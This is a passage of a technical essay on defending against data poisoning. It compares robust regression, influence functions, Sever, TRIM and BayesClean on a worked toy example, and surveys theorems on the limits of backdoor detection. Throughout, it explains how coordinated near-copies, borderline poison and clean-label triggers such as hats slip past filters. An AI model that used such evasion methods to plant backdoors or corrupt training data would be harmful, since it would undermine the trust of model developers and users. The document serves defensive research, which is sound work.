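Small changes in what an analyst removes can also change the conclusion. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* re-examines a regression of American stock returns on inflation and output growth over 28 years. Two years, 1979 and 1980, had robust residuals of 2.60 and 2.82, barely outside the band. Without them, the effect of inflation changed from insignificant to significant. The paper presents this as evidence that the original analysis was misleading, but a sceptic could equally say that two borderline cases should not determine the conclusion.

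Fung treats the points flagged by a robust method as suspected outliers. The analyst sets them aside, adds them back to the reduced sample step by step, and computes diagnostic measures for each one. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces a similar two-step approach to Atkinson (1986), who used least median of squares to find possible groups of outliers and single-point measures to confirm them.

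A simple check of this kind on the seven points would start by fitting the five ordinary ones, with G and B set aside. With σ = 0.5, the prediction at x = 10 is 10, and the standard deviation of a new output around it is about 1.67. G matches the prediction exactly, so it goes back into the fit, while B differs by 20, or 12 standard deviations, and stays out. Adding G makes the line at x = 10 much more certain and puts B 29 standard deviations away, so keeping the good leverage point makes the bad one easier to recognise.

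Fung tested the stepwise method on two data sets. On the first, which contained ten bad and four good leverage points, combining it with robust methods gave satisfactory results. On the second, which had 28 observations, the robust methods flagged four observations at one cutoff and ten at another, but the stepwise method confirmed only one. Lee and Fung (1997) extended the approach to generalized linear models and nonlinear regression, using simulation to decide how extreme a suspect observation must be.

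The confirmation step probably removes much of the objection when errors are accidental. It is less reassuring against an attacker, because it would readmit a poisoned point placed just inside the limit. That point would shift the line a little and make the next poisoned point easier to readmit.

Pitsoulis and Zioutas's penalised trimmed squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals of the points it keeps plus a penalty of (cσ̂)² for each point it deletes, where σ̂ is a robust estimate of the noise scale and c is a chosen cutoff. The number of deletions is therefore not fixed in advance, and the method deletes a point only when keeping it would add more to the total than the penalty. With the two copies of B, σ = 0.5 and c = 2.5, deleting both copies leaves a perfect fit and a total of 3.1, while the lowest total with both kept is 7.8. For groups of nearly identical high-leverage points,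 Pitsoulis and Zioutas lower the penalty according to robust distance, so that a distant point needs a smaller residual to stay. This protects better against masking but makes valid points far from the centre more likely to be deleted.

### TRIM: trimming poisoned data

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues adapted least trimmed squares into a defence against poisoning, which they called TRIM. It assumes N training examples, of which n are clean and p are poisoned, and works as follows:

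1. Pick n of the N examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every example from this fit, and keep the n examples with the smallest residuals.
3. Refit the model to those n examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The algorithm always stops, and in the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds, but it can stop at the wrong fit. With n = 6, the seven points have seven possible starting subsets. Six lead to y = x and discard B. The seventh leaves out G, and the algorithm then converges to the line with slope −0.79 and never adds G back. With a second copy of B, only 11 of the 28 possible starting subsets lead to y = x. An analyst can run the algorithm from many starting subsets and keep the fit with the lowest loss, which would be zero for y = x.

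Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for ordinary least squares, some subset of (1 − α)n clean examples, where α = p/n, has a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the model would have had on the clean training data without poisoning. At α = 20 per cent, the factor is 1.25. The bound holds however the attacker chose the poisoned points. However, the fit can be poor on the remaining share α of the clean examples, and these may be the rare ones.

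The experiments used data on warfarin doses, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and house prices. Each dataset had 1,400 records and, after preprocessing, 89 to 275 input variables. Poisoned points made up 4 to 20 per cent of the training data. For ridge and LASSO regression, two standard forms of linear regression that penalise large coefficients, TRIM's mean squared error was never more than 1 per cent above that of the unpoisoned model. With LASSO on the house prices, it was 6.42 per cent lower than the unpoisoned model's, perhaps because trimming also removed some unpoisoned records that fit the model poorly.

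Older defences did far worse. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by about 60. Huber regression made the error 3.28 times worse than with no defence. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and rejects models with too many outliers, reduced the error to 4.66 times the unpoisoned level.

These results were impressive for their time, but the setting favoured the defender. TRIM requires the defender to specify the number of poisoned points. If that number is too high, TRIM discards the valid examples that fit worst, and if it is too low, TRIM keeps some of the poison. The attacker also optimized the poison against an undefended model, not TRIM. Finally, the attacks aimed to raise the error everywhere, which tends to leave large residuals from a good fit, whereas a backdoor only has to change what the model does when the trigger is present.

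TRIM uses only the residual and ignores distance. It is therefore the reverse of covariate filtering, which screens inputs and ignores outputs.

### Class maps

A classifier predicts a category, so an observation has no numerical residual. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2021), in *Class maps for visualizing classification results*, replace it with the probability of the alternative class, or PAC. Let p₁ be the probability that the classifier gives to an example's recorded label, and p₂ the highest probability that it gives to any other class. Then

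PAC = p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

If the classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the PAC is 0.33. A value above 0.5 means the classifier gives another class a higher probability than the recorded label, and a value near 1 means the label fits very badly.

The counterpart of robust distance is farness. For an example i with recorded class g, let D(i, g) be a distance from i to g that suits the classifier. The farness of i is the probability that a random member of g lies no further from the class than i does:

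farness(i) = P[D(x, g) ≤ D(i, g)].

A farness of 0.99, the default cutoff, means that the example lies further out than 99 per cent of its class. A class map plots PAC against farness for all examples with the same label. Examples with high farness and low PAC correspond to good leverage points, and those with high farness and high PAC correspond to bad ones. The map also marks examples that are far from every class, which helps to explain a high PAC. A high-PAC example that lies well inside another class probably has the wrong label, while one that is far from every class is more likely to be a strange image.

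Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, applied class maps to a 56-layer neural network trained to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. The network was 94 per cent accurate on the 10,000 test images. One image labelled "cat" had the highest PAC in its class and a very high farness, and it actually showed a frog. This labelling error would have been harder to find in a plain list of misclassified images.

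The same corner of the map also held valid examples. Three seaplanes surrounded by water had the correct label "airplane", but the network classified them as ships. It also classified a cat in a blue container as a ship. The corner for good leverage points held two airplanes that the network classified correctly, one photographed from an unusual angle and one with an odd shape, possibly a stealth aircraft. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw conclude that atypical images caused more of the network's errors than wrong labels did. Filtering out every test image with high PAC and high farness would therefore remove several rare valid images along with the frog.

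For the network, D is a Mahalanobis distance on its ten output scores rather than on thousands of pixel values. But D uses the ordinary mean and covariance of each class, so a group of poisoned examples could distort these estimates and escape detection. *Robust discriminant analysis* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) instead uses the MCD within each class, for classifiers that model each class as a normal distribution. This protects both the distances and the classifier if most of each class is clean.

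### What the two measures require

Both measures need a clean majority, and sometimes slightly more. With four copies of B in the small example, six of the ten points lie on y = x, and least trimmed squares still finds that line with k = 6, the value that gives the highest breakdown point. With five copies, that value is still 6 and six of the eleven points are clean, but a line through B and any one ordinary point also passes through six points. The trimmed sum is then zero for several lines, so the fit is not unique.

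The distances fail even earlier, with four copies of B. Half of the ten inputs then lie at x = 10, because G is there too. The tightest six inputs are the five at x = 10 and the one at x = 2, so the robust centre moves to 8.7 and the points at x = 10 no longer look unusual. An attacker who places poison next to a cluster of rare valid examples can use those examples to help move the centre. Most realistic attacks control a far smaller share of the whole data set, but their share of one class or one small source may be much larger.

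The model must also have the right form. If the true relation flattened out beyond x = 2, a correct observation at (10, 4) would have a robust residual of −12 on the scale of the table and would be classed with B as a bad leverage point. Raymaekers and colleagues found a similar problem with handwritten digits, using a classifier that describes each digit by a single normal distribution. It misclassified 306 of 6,742 images of the digit 1, all with high farness. It classified 104 of them as 2s, and most of these were correct 1s with a horizontal stroke at the base. Only a minority of writers draw the digit that way, so their 1s fall in the same part of the map as mislabelled images would. Rousseeuw and Hubert therefore treat flagging as the start of an investigation into why a point is unusual, which is realistic for 21 records from a factory but hardly for billions of documents.

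Finally, there must be many more examples (n) than dimensions (d). Rousseeuw and Hubert state that the MCD requires n > d, works best when n > 5d, and needs replacing above about 20 dimensions. One replacement reduces the inputs to a few robust principal components, and another mixes the covariance matrix with a fixed, well-conditioned one. Both let us compute a distance, but the first would miss poison that differs from clean data only in a direction it discards.

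Residuals have a similar problem when a model has enough parameters to fit every example. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw also drew class maps for the CIFAR-10 training images, and found the maps uneventful because the network predicted the given label for every image, so every label, right or wrong, had a PAC below 0.5. A defender can instead use signals from earlier in training, or score each example with a network trained on other examples. The second method should expose an isolated wrong label, but probably not a backdoor, because the other examples with the same trigger would have trained the network to predict the attacker's label, and the PAC would be low.

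## The view that one combined score is enough

The outlier map needs two measures and a cutoff for each. A single score would be simpler, and there is a good argument that it could be enough. An example changes a fitted model only through its influence on the parameters, which depends on both its input and its residual. A filter that ranked examples by this influence could remove the harmful ones without identifying which of the four types each one was.

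### What a gradient combines

The gradient of an example's loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. For the squared error ½(y − β₀ − β₁x)², the gradient with respect to the intercept and the slope is

(−r, −rx),

where r is the residual. Least squares settles on the line at which the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.

At the line y = x, the gradient is (0, 0) for G and (20, 200) for B. The vertical outlier at (0, −20) has the same residual as B, but its gradient is (20, 0), so it does not pull on the slope. The gradient is small for regular observations and good leverage points, both of which a filter should keep, and largest for bad leverage points.

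Noise makes this a little less clear-cut. With σ = 0.5, the slope part of a valid observation's gradient has a standard deviation of 1 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 10, so any fixed cutoff rejects good leverage points more often than ordinary ones. B's 200 would still stand out clearly. A worse problem is that these figures are calculated from the correct line, which the analyst does not have.

Gradients have a practical advantage over distances because gradients can be computed for any model that learns by gradient descent, including a neural network with far too many inputs to estimate a robust covariance matrix.

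### Cook's distance

In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed measuring how far all the fitted values move when an analyst deletes one observation. Cook's distance is the sum of the squared movements divided by pσ̂², where p is the number of coefficients and σ̂² is the estimated noise variance. For least squares it equals

D = r²/(pσ̂²) × h/(1 − h)²,

so the analyst does not have to refit anything. A common rule of thumb is to look closely at any observation with D above 1.

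When B is added to the five ordinary points, its Cook's distance is D = 20.4, and none of the ordinary points exceeds 0.38. B has the highest score even though three ordinary points have larger residuals, because dividing by (1 − h)² undoes the effect of B's own pull on the line. When G is added instead, its residual is 0, so its Cook's distance is also 0.

That value is zero only because the example has no noise. With a known σ, the Cook's distance of a valid observation averages h/(p(1 − h)), which is 5.1 for a point placed like G and at most 0.23 for the others. With normal noise, a valid G would exceed 1 about two-thirds of the time, so deleting everything above 1 would remove most good leverage points as extreme as G.

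When two copies of B are added to the five ordinary points, each copy has a Cook's distance of only 0.10, while the valid point at x = −2 has 0.46. The copies mask each other because deleting one leaves the other in the fit, so the slope moves only from −0.87 to −0.79.

When the errors are random, however, influence works much better than leverage at distinguishing corrupted points from clean ones. In *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014) simulated 100,000 observations with 500 inputs and added noise to the inputs of some of them. With 30 per cent of the observations corrupted, the leverage of corrupted and clean points had almost the same distribution. The influence of corrupted points, measured by an unscaled Cook's distance, was typically much larger, although some corrupted points had little. Corruption raised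 a point's average leverage by only about 16 per cent, because the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 1 for the clean inputs. But the model multiplies the errors in all 500 inputs by their coefficients and adds them up, so corruption made the typical residual about eight times as large, which increased influence much more.

McWilliams and colleagues turned this into a fitting method that samples observations with probability proportional to 1/D and runs least squares on the subsample. The bias of ordinary least squares grows with both the share of corrupted observations and the size of the corruption, while their bound for the subsampled fit depends only on the share. On records of 13,000 US Airways flights, the method predicted delays better than least squares on all the data once the subsample exceeded about 3,000 flights. The model assumes that corrupted points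 are not coordinated, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs against attackers who place several points together.

### Influence functions

Cook's formula is exact only for least squares. For most other models, measuring the effect of deleting each example would mean retraining once per example. An influence function estimates the effect instead. It gives every example a weight of 1, works out how fast the fitted parameters change as one weight begins to fall, and extrapolates to a weight of zero. The estimated change in the parameters from removing example i is

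H⁻¹gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying this change by the gradient of a test example's loss gives the estimated effect on that test example.

For the slope of a least-squares line, the estimate is −r(x − x̄)/S. With B added to the five ordinary points, this gives 0.16, but removing B raises the slope by 1.79. The estimate is too small because it keeps H fixed. Most of H comes from B, so H shrinks as B's weight falls, and the line becomes freer to move.

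Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recompute the Hessian without the example being scored. For linear and logistic regression, this only requires multiplying the plain estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is a generalized hat value in the logistic case. For B this gives 0.16/0.089 = 1.79, the exact effect of removing it. Rescaling also makes B far easier to find, because it raises B's score from only 1.3 times that of the point at x = −2 to nearly ten times.

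Plain scores get worse at detecting an outlier as it gets more extreme. If B lay at (100, −100), its plain score for the slope would be 0.002, lower than the scores of four of the five ordinary points. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* proves that this happens quite generally when a point moves far enough away. In one of its tests, adding a single point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) to 1,000 others changed the fitted slope from about −1 to about 1. Choosing a point to remove by plain score led to one of the 1,000, whereas calculating the exact effect of deleting each point led to the distant one.

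Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two versions using logistic regression on images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples at a time. The rescaled estimates closely matched the true effects, while the plain ones usually underestimated them. When they added a mislabelled picture of a car to the training data, the rescaled score again predicted the effect of removing it much better than the plain score did. But they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

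One reason is that both versions estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member alone. For two copies of B, the exact single effects on the slope add up to 0.17, but removing both copies changes it by 1.87. The accuracy theorem for rescaled influence assumes that different examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated ways, and an attacker can easily violate this assumption by planting near-copies.

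Removing one point at a time and refitting helps. In a second test in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, ten points far from 1,000 others changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Ranking points by plain influence or by the exact effect of deleting each one alone selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points. Repeatedly deleting the most influential point and refitting selected exactly the ten distant points. However, that search looked for deletions that would reverse the sign of the slope, which relies on knowing the direction of the error, and a defender usually doesn't know it. If an analyst instead deletes the point with the largest Cook's distance, and the data contain two copies of B, the first point deleted is the valid one at x = −2.

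Deep networks add another difficulty, because their Hessian is too large to compute exactly and has to be approximated. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested two leading approximations on image classifiers in *Δ-Influence*. For CIFAR-10, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in each of three attacks and gave each method one test image that the attack had affected. The better-known approximation, EK-FAC, found between 17 and 100 per cent of the poisoned images, but only 0.8 to 2.9 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. Since 1 per cent of the training images were poisoned, 0.8 per cent is slightly worse than picking at random. At 2.9 per cent, finding all 500 meant flagging about 17,000 images, a third of the training set.

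In their own method, Li and colleagues measure how each training image's influence changes when they give the affected test image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it. These changes break the link between the test image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned images drops almost every time, while that of most clean images shows no consistent trend. The method flags an image when its influence drops sharply under nearly all the changes. On CIFAR-10, only 3.3 to 17.6 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned, so most were clean. After retraining without the flagged images, however, every attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

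In one clean-label attack, the method found only 19 per cent of the poisoned images, but removing them reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the other 81 per cent left the rate at 100 per cent. A filter based on influence may therefore stop an attack without finding every poisoned example. However, Li and colleagues' method requires at least one example of the attack at work, so it can only trace a known problem and cannot screen data in advance.

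### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, addressed the problem of coordinated points directly. They reasoned that a small group of outliers can have a large effect only if its gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Such a group should stand out when the gradients are examined together, even if no single member looks unusual. Their algorithm, also called Sever, works as follows:

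1. Fit the model to all the remaining examples.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.
4. Score each example by τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)².
5. If the scores add up to less than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and return to step 1.

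This is much the same filter that Pensia and colleagues apply to inputs. Applying it to gradients also takes the outputs into account, so a distant input alone is no longer enough to get a point removed.

The main theorem assumes that the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most s² in every direction, for all parameter values, and that their average is close to its true value. If a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, Sever ends, with probability at least 9/10, at parameters where the average gradient on clean data is at most of order s√ε, plus a small allowance for imperfect optimization. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters. A small average gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum if the loss is convex, but it may not for a neural network, because training can stop at a poor solution.

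For linear regression, the assumption again rules out very heavy-tailed inputs by limiting their fourth moment. The theorem for this case also requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the fraction of examples that are corrupted. With ten inputs and 1 per cent corruption, this is about a billion examples, ignoring constants.

The guarantee concerns the average loss on clean data. A backdoor barely changes that average, so a model with a working backdoor can satisfy the guarantee.

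The table shows Sever's scores on the small example.

| Points in the fit | Score of G | Score of each B | Highest score of an ordinary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and B | – | 322 | 68 |
| Five and two copies of B | – | 88 | 75 |
| Five, G and B | 9,178 | 11,066 | 18 |
| Five, G and two copies of B | 16,837 | 5,075 | 34 |

In the third row, G and B have nearly the same score because the first fitted line runs between them. If an analyst removes only the top scorer, B, the refitted line is y = x and G's score falls to 0. Removing the top two scorers removes G as well. The random cutoff in step 5 always removes B, but it also removes G 83 per cent of the time.

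With two copies of B, G has the highest score, so Sever removes it first. The second row then applies, and the copies of B score slightly higher than any ordinary point. Removing one point per round, Sever takes out both copies in the next two rounds, and the slope returns to 1. Filters based on the residual or on Cook's distance also remove G first, but they remove a valid point next. Sever therefore protects the slope better than either of them, but it still loses the good leverage point.

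### Sever's results on drug and spam data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues simplified step 5 by removing a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds. They compared Sever with RANSAC and with filters that removed examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients.

The first real data set had 4,084 compounds with 410 variables each, and the task was to predict a measure of drug activity. With outliers equal to 10 per cent of the clean training data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42. The other methods' errors ranged from 1.51 to 2.33, and the model trained without outliers had an error of 1.23. The other task was to recognize spam among emails from the energy company Enron, each with over 5,000 variables. At 1 per cent outliers, Sever misclassified at most 7.34 per cent of the test emails under any of the attacks, compared with 13.43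 to 20.48 per cent for the other methods and 3 per cent without outliers.

On the regression data, most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter once there were enough outliers. The outliers' scores lay within the normal range, so these filters removed mainly valid examples, and the outliers became a larger share of what remained. The filter based on large gradients is especially informative because it uses the same gradients as Sever and differs only in ignoring whether they point the same way. A combined score is evidently not enough if it is computed for each example in isolation.

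Although Sever succeeded, at least half of the examples it removed in the regression tests must have been valid, because it ran for four rounds and removed about twice as many examples as there were outliers. With 3 per cent outliers in the spam data, six of 48 attacks defeated the two-round version, with errors of up to 13.53 per cent. The model had classified some outliers correctly in the first round, so their gradients were zero and Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4 per cent.

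### Rare groups that the model has not fitted

A group of valid examples can also have large gradients that point the same way. Suppose again that the true relation flattens out beyond x = 2, and that 1 per cent of the observations are correct points at (10, 4). Each has a slope gradient of 60 relative to the line y = x, in the same direction as B's 200. Together they add 0.01 × 60² = 36 to the variance of the slope gradients, while ordinary observations with σ = 0.5 add only about 0.5. Sever's top direction would therefore align with the rare group's gradients, and the filter would remove that group first.

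Such a group violates the theorem's assumption unless s is so large that the guarantee becomes weak. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few large singular values, whereas their method works best when there are none. They suggest adapting the method to allow for this, but allowing for known structure would not help with a rare group that nobody had thought of.

A more flexible model, such as a curve that bends at x = 2, would fit the correct points and reduce their gradients to nearly zero, so the filter would keep them. But a model flexible enough to fit the poison would reduce the poison's gradients too. A high gradient score means that the model has not fitted an example, which can happen because the example is wrong or rare.

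Some recent work on language models avoids fitting the suspect data before scoring it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take a pretrained model and compute the gradient of each fine-tuning example at the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and they measure how evenly its strength is spread over different directions. If pⱼ is the share of the j-th singular value among the k largest, the score is

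−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)/log k,

which is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all k are equally strong. They expected higher scores for poisoned examples, which have to teach the model both the normal task and the response to the trigger. The cutoff goes in the gap between the low and the high scores. No example's score depends on the others, so near-copies cannot hide one another.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on four question-answering data sets with four attacks each, the filter found every poisoned example, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero in all 16 cases. On one data set, WebQA, 42 to 46 per cent of the removed examples were valid. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, that amounts to 8 to 10 per cent of all valid examples. Accuracy on clean questions stayed within about two percentage points of the undefended model's, but average accuracy is a poor measure of performance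 on rare questions. All the attacks planted the same misleading output, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for attacks with other aims.

Some defences use such scores alongside other checks. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarize text, ranks training examples by their influence on 1,000 clean documents. It then passes the highest-ranked examples to a second filter that examines their meaning.

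### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, combine input and residual in a different way. Their defence, BayesClean, uses Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single value. The variance of the prediction at input x is

σ̂² + xᵀΣx,

where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance and Σ describes how uncertain the coefficients still are. The second term is large for inputs far from the rest of the data. BayesClean divides an example's distance from the predicted output by the square root of this variance and rejects the example if the result is too large. The defender does not need to know how many examples are poisoned or have a trusted set, and the cutoffs are the same for every data set.

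Sever and BayesClean therefore treat leverage in opposite ways. With the five ordinary points and σ = 0.5, a residual of 3 gives a slope gradient of 6 at x = 2 and 30 at x = 10 in Sever. In BayesClean, with very little prior information about the coefficients, the same residual is 4.7 standard deviations at x = 2 but only 1.8 at x = 10. Sever is stricter with distant points because they can do more damage, while BayesClean is more lenient with them because the data provide less information about the correct output there. Both reasons are sound, and anyone designing a single score has to choose how to trade one against the other.

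The lenient choice protects valid leverage points, but it can also let poisoned points through. The predictive standard deviation at x = 10 is again 1.67, so a poisoned point at (10, 7), 3 below the line, is only 1.8 standard deviations away and would pass any usual cutoff. Including it reduces the slope from 1 to 0.73. If G arrived later, it would lie 4.0 standard deviations from the new prediction, and the filter would reject G, a valid point, because it had accepted the poisoned one.

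In practice, BayesClean fits its model to all the data, including the suspect points. The line then passes close to (10, 7), which is only 0.4 standard deviations away if σ is still 0.5. The residual of a valid point in the fit has a variance of σ²(1 − h), compared with σ²(1 + h) for a new point at the same input. BayesClean uses the larger variance for both. At h = 0.91, this makes it 4.6 times as lenient as a test designed for points already in the fit. The difference is negligible in a large data set where every hat value is small, but it matters for isolated points, which are the main concern here.

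Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Some attacks were aggressive, while others kept the poisoned points close to the clean data. Against the least conspicuous attacks, most of the existing defences, including TRIM and Sever, produced larger errors than using no defence. The existing defences generally worked at low rates of poisoning and failed at high ones, where the poison had shifted the model so far that valid points had larger errors than poisoned ones. BayesClean was about as good at low rates and better than most of the others once poison exceeded 20 to 30 per cent of the training data. In a simple illustration, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at about 24 per cent even though it was given the correct number to remove, while BayesClean still worked at 30 per cent.

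This stability may arise partly because BayesClean filters less strictly when the data look noisy. Poison that does not fit the model raises the estimated noise, which widens the range of acceptable outputs. The wider range makes BayesClean less likely to discard many valid examples, but it also lets more poison through. In the small example, B raises the estimated noise variance to 8.9 and lies only 0.4 predictive standard deviations from the fitted line, so filtering by this score would keep it.

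## The view that no filter can separate them without further assumptions

Every filter so far that can separate G from B does so by comparing their outputs with a fitted model. In the small example, that model is a straight line, so the five ordinary points near x = 0 determine the expected output at x = 10. Critics of filtering object that the straight line is an assumption, and that the ordinary points cannot confirm it at x = 10.

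A slightly more flexible model shows how much depends on it. For any constant c, the curve

y = x + c·x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)

passes through all five ordinary points. With c = 0 it is the line y = x, which also passes through G. With c = −1/4752 it passes through B instead, yet between x = −2 and x = 2 it stays within 0.001 of the line. More ordinary points in that range would not help anyone to choose between the two curves unless the noise was tiny. An analyst may prefer the line because it is simpler, but that preference comes from outside the data.

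An even more flexible model could base its prediction in each region on the examples in that region alone. At x = 10 it would use only G and B. If it predicts their average of 0, both residuals have size 10. Adding a second copy of B lowers the average to −3.3, and G then has the larger residual, 13.3 against 6.7. Points are "good" or "bad" relative to the majority, and for this model the majority at x = 10 is now B.

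### A theorem about rare groups

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this for classification in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study attacks that ruin a model's accuracy on one group of inputs but not on others. The simplest attack adds examples like those in the group, with the wrong label, to the training data.

The theorem assumes that the data come from what they call a noisy k-subpopulation mixture:

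- The inputs fall into k groups that do not overlap, and the learner can tell which group an input belongs to.
- Group i makes up a share αᵢ of the data, which the learner does not know.
- Each label is 0 or 1, and in group i a label is 1 with probability pᵢ.

A learner is locally dependent if its prediction for a group depends only on the labels of the training examples in that group. If such a learner also minimizes the number of training errors, it predicts the majority label of each group.

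The theorem states that, for any training set of n examples, an attacker can leave every such learner with less than an even chance of returning its original classifier by adding at most n/k examples. In the proof, the attacker targets the smallest of the k groups, which has m examples, where m is at most n/k. The attacker copies each of these examples with the opposite label, so the group now has m labels of each kind. The data would look exactly the same if the copies were genuine and the originals were fake, so the learner can do no better than guess. One more flipped example would be enough for the attack to succeed.

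When the groups differ in size, the attack can require far fewer poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the n training examples, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples nearly always suffice. Jagielski and colleagues consider 1,000 training examples in five groups, the smallest with a share of 1 per cent. The first bound is 200 poisoned examples, but 20 are enough with a probability above 99 per cent.

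Running a filter first does not help if the filter also treats each group separately, because the same tie arises. Robust regression needs a clean majority in the data as a whole, but a locally dependent learner needs one in every group. An attacker can overturn that majority with the fewest poisoned examples in the rarest group.

The theorem covers only locally dependent models, which do not share information between groups. Nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and some linear models with more parameters than examples are locally dependent, but for neural networks the evidence is experimental. Jagielski and colleagues found that real networks fit the description only partly. With two poisoned examples for every clean one in a group, a locally dependent learner should get the whole group wrong, yet no group in their tests fell to zero accuracy. Still, with one poisoned image per clean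 one, a network they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lost an average of 62 percentage points of accuracy on the five worst-hit groups, and only a little over one point elsewhere. The theorem also does not rule out defences that use human judgement, such as checking the model on carefully annotated data.

### Whether larger models behave more locally

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) replace this all-or-nothing definition with a scale. They compare the learner's predictions for a training example with its predictions for a random member of the same group. The learner is δ-local if, for every example, the probability of each label differs by at most δ between the two. The learner in the theorem is the case where δ is zero. They hypothesize that δ shrinks as models grow, because larger models have more capacity to memorize small groups.

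On artificial data with two input variables, poisoning one group barely moved the boundary that logistic regression drew between the classes, because nearby groups with correct labels kept it in place. A neural network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the poisoned group.

They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. The strongest attack they ran on all three flipped two-thirds of the labels in one group. Under this attack, the largest models lost 89 per cent more accuracy on the attacked group than the smallest models did for the census records, 45 per cent more for the comments and 22 per cent more for the photographs. The gap was widest for some medium-sized groups. On 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

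The smallest groups fit the hypothesis less well. The theorem predicts that they are the easiest to attack, but they lost only 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalize the wrong labels across the group. The groups came from human annotations such as age and hair colour, and a network need not treat such a category as one unit. If it memorizes each flipped label separately, the other members of the group are unaffected. Such memorization does not make the poisoned examples easier to filter, because a region with a single example has no local majority to compare it with. The experiments also support the link between size and locality only indirectly, because they measured damage rather than δ.

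### Planted triggers and natural features

The trigger in a backdoor attack creates a new group, the inputs that contain it. Every training example in that group comes from the attacker, so the attack does not have to outnumber any clean examples. A rare valid group looks much the same, because it also consists of a few examples that share an unusual feature and have consistent labels.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the resulting dataset tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. In the terms of robust statistics, each picture of a cat in a hat is a good leverage point, because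 its input is unusual and its label is correct. The attack depends on the number of such pictures, so a filter that examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Their other example uses only genuine training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. Anyone who controls the input can use this like a backdoor. A filter that removed every feature with this effect would also remove the tennis balls.

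Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector only has to decide whether a training set contains any backdoored examples, which is easier than finding them. It can use the exact distribution of clean data, and the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap by no more than a small amount β. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. If there are M possible examples, reliable detection needs a training set of order √(βM) examples. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with β at 1 per cent and an error rate of 25 per cent, the formula gives about 10³⁶⁹⁸ images.

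The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose all M examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret subset that contains a fraction β of them. The two distributions overlap very little, but a sample from the subset looks like a clean sample until examples start to repeat, which takes about √(βM) draws.

This is a worst case over every conceivable kind of data, and real photographs are far from evenly spread over all possible patterns of pixels. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they conclude that any method that works must depend on some knowledge of the attack, whether or not the method's designers state it.

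Khaddaj and colleagues looked for such hidden assumptions in existing defences and found four.

| What the defence assumes | How an attack can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| A network's internal representations of poisoned and clean examples lie apart | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison whose representations overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the image | The attacker can use a large but inconspicuous trigger, such as a hat |
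| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label poison can improve it |
| Features that occur in more examples than the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy | In real data, many useful features occur in only a few examples |

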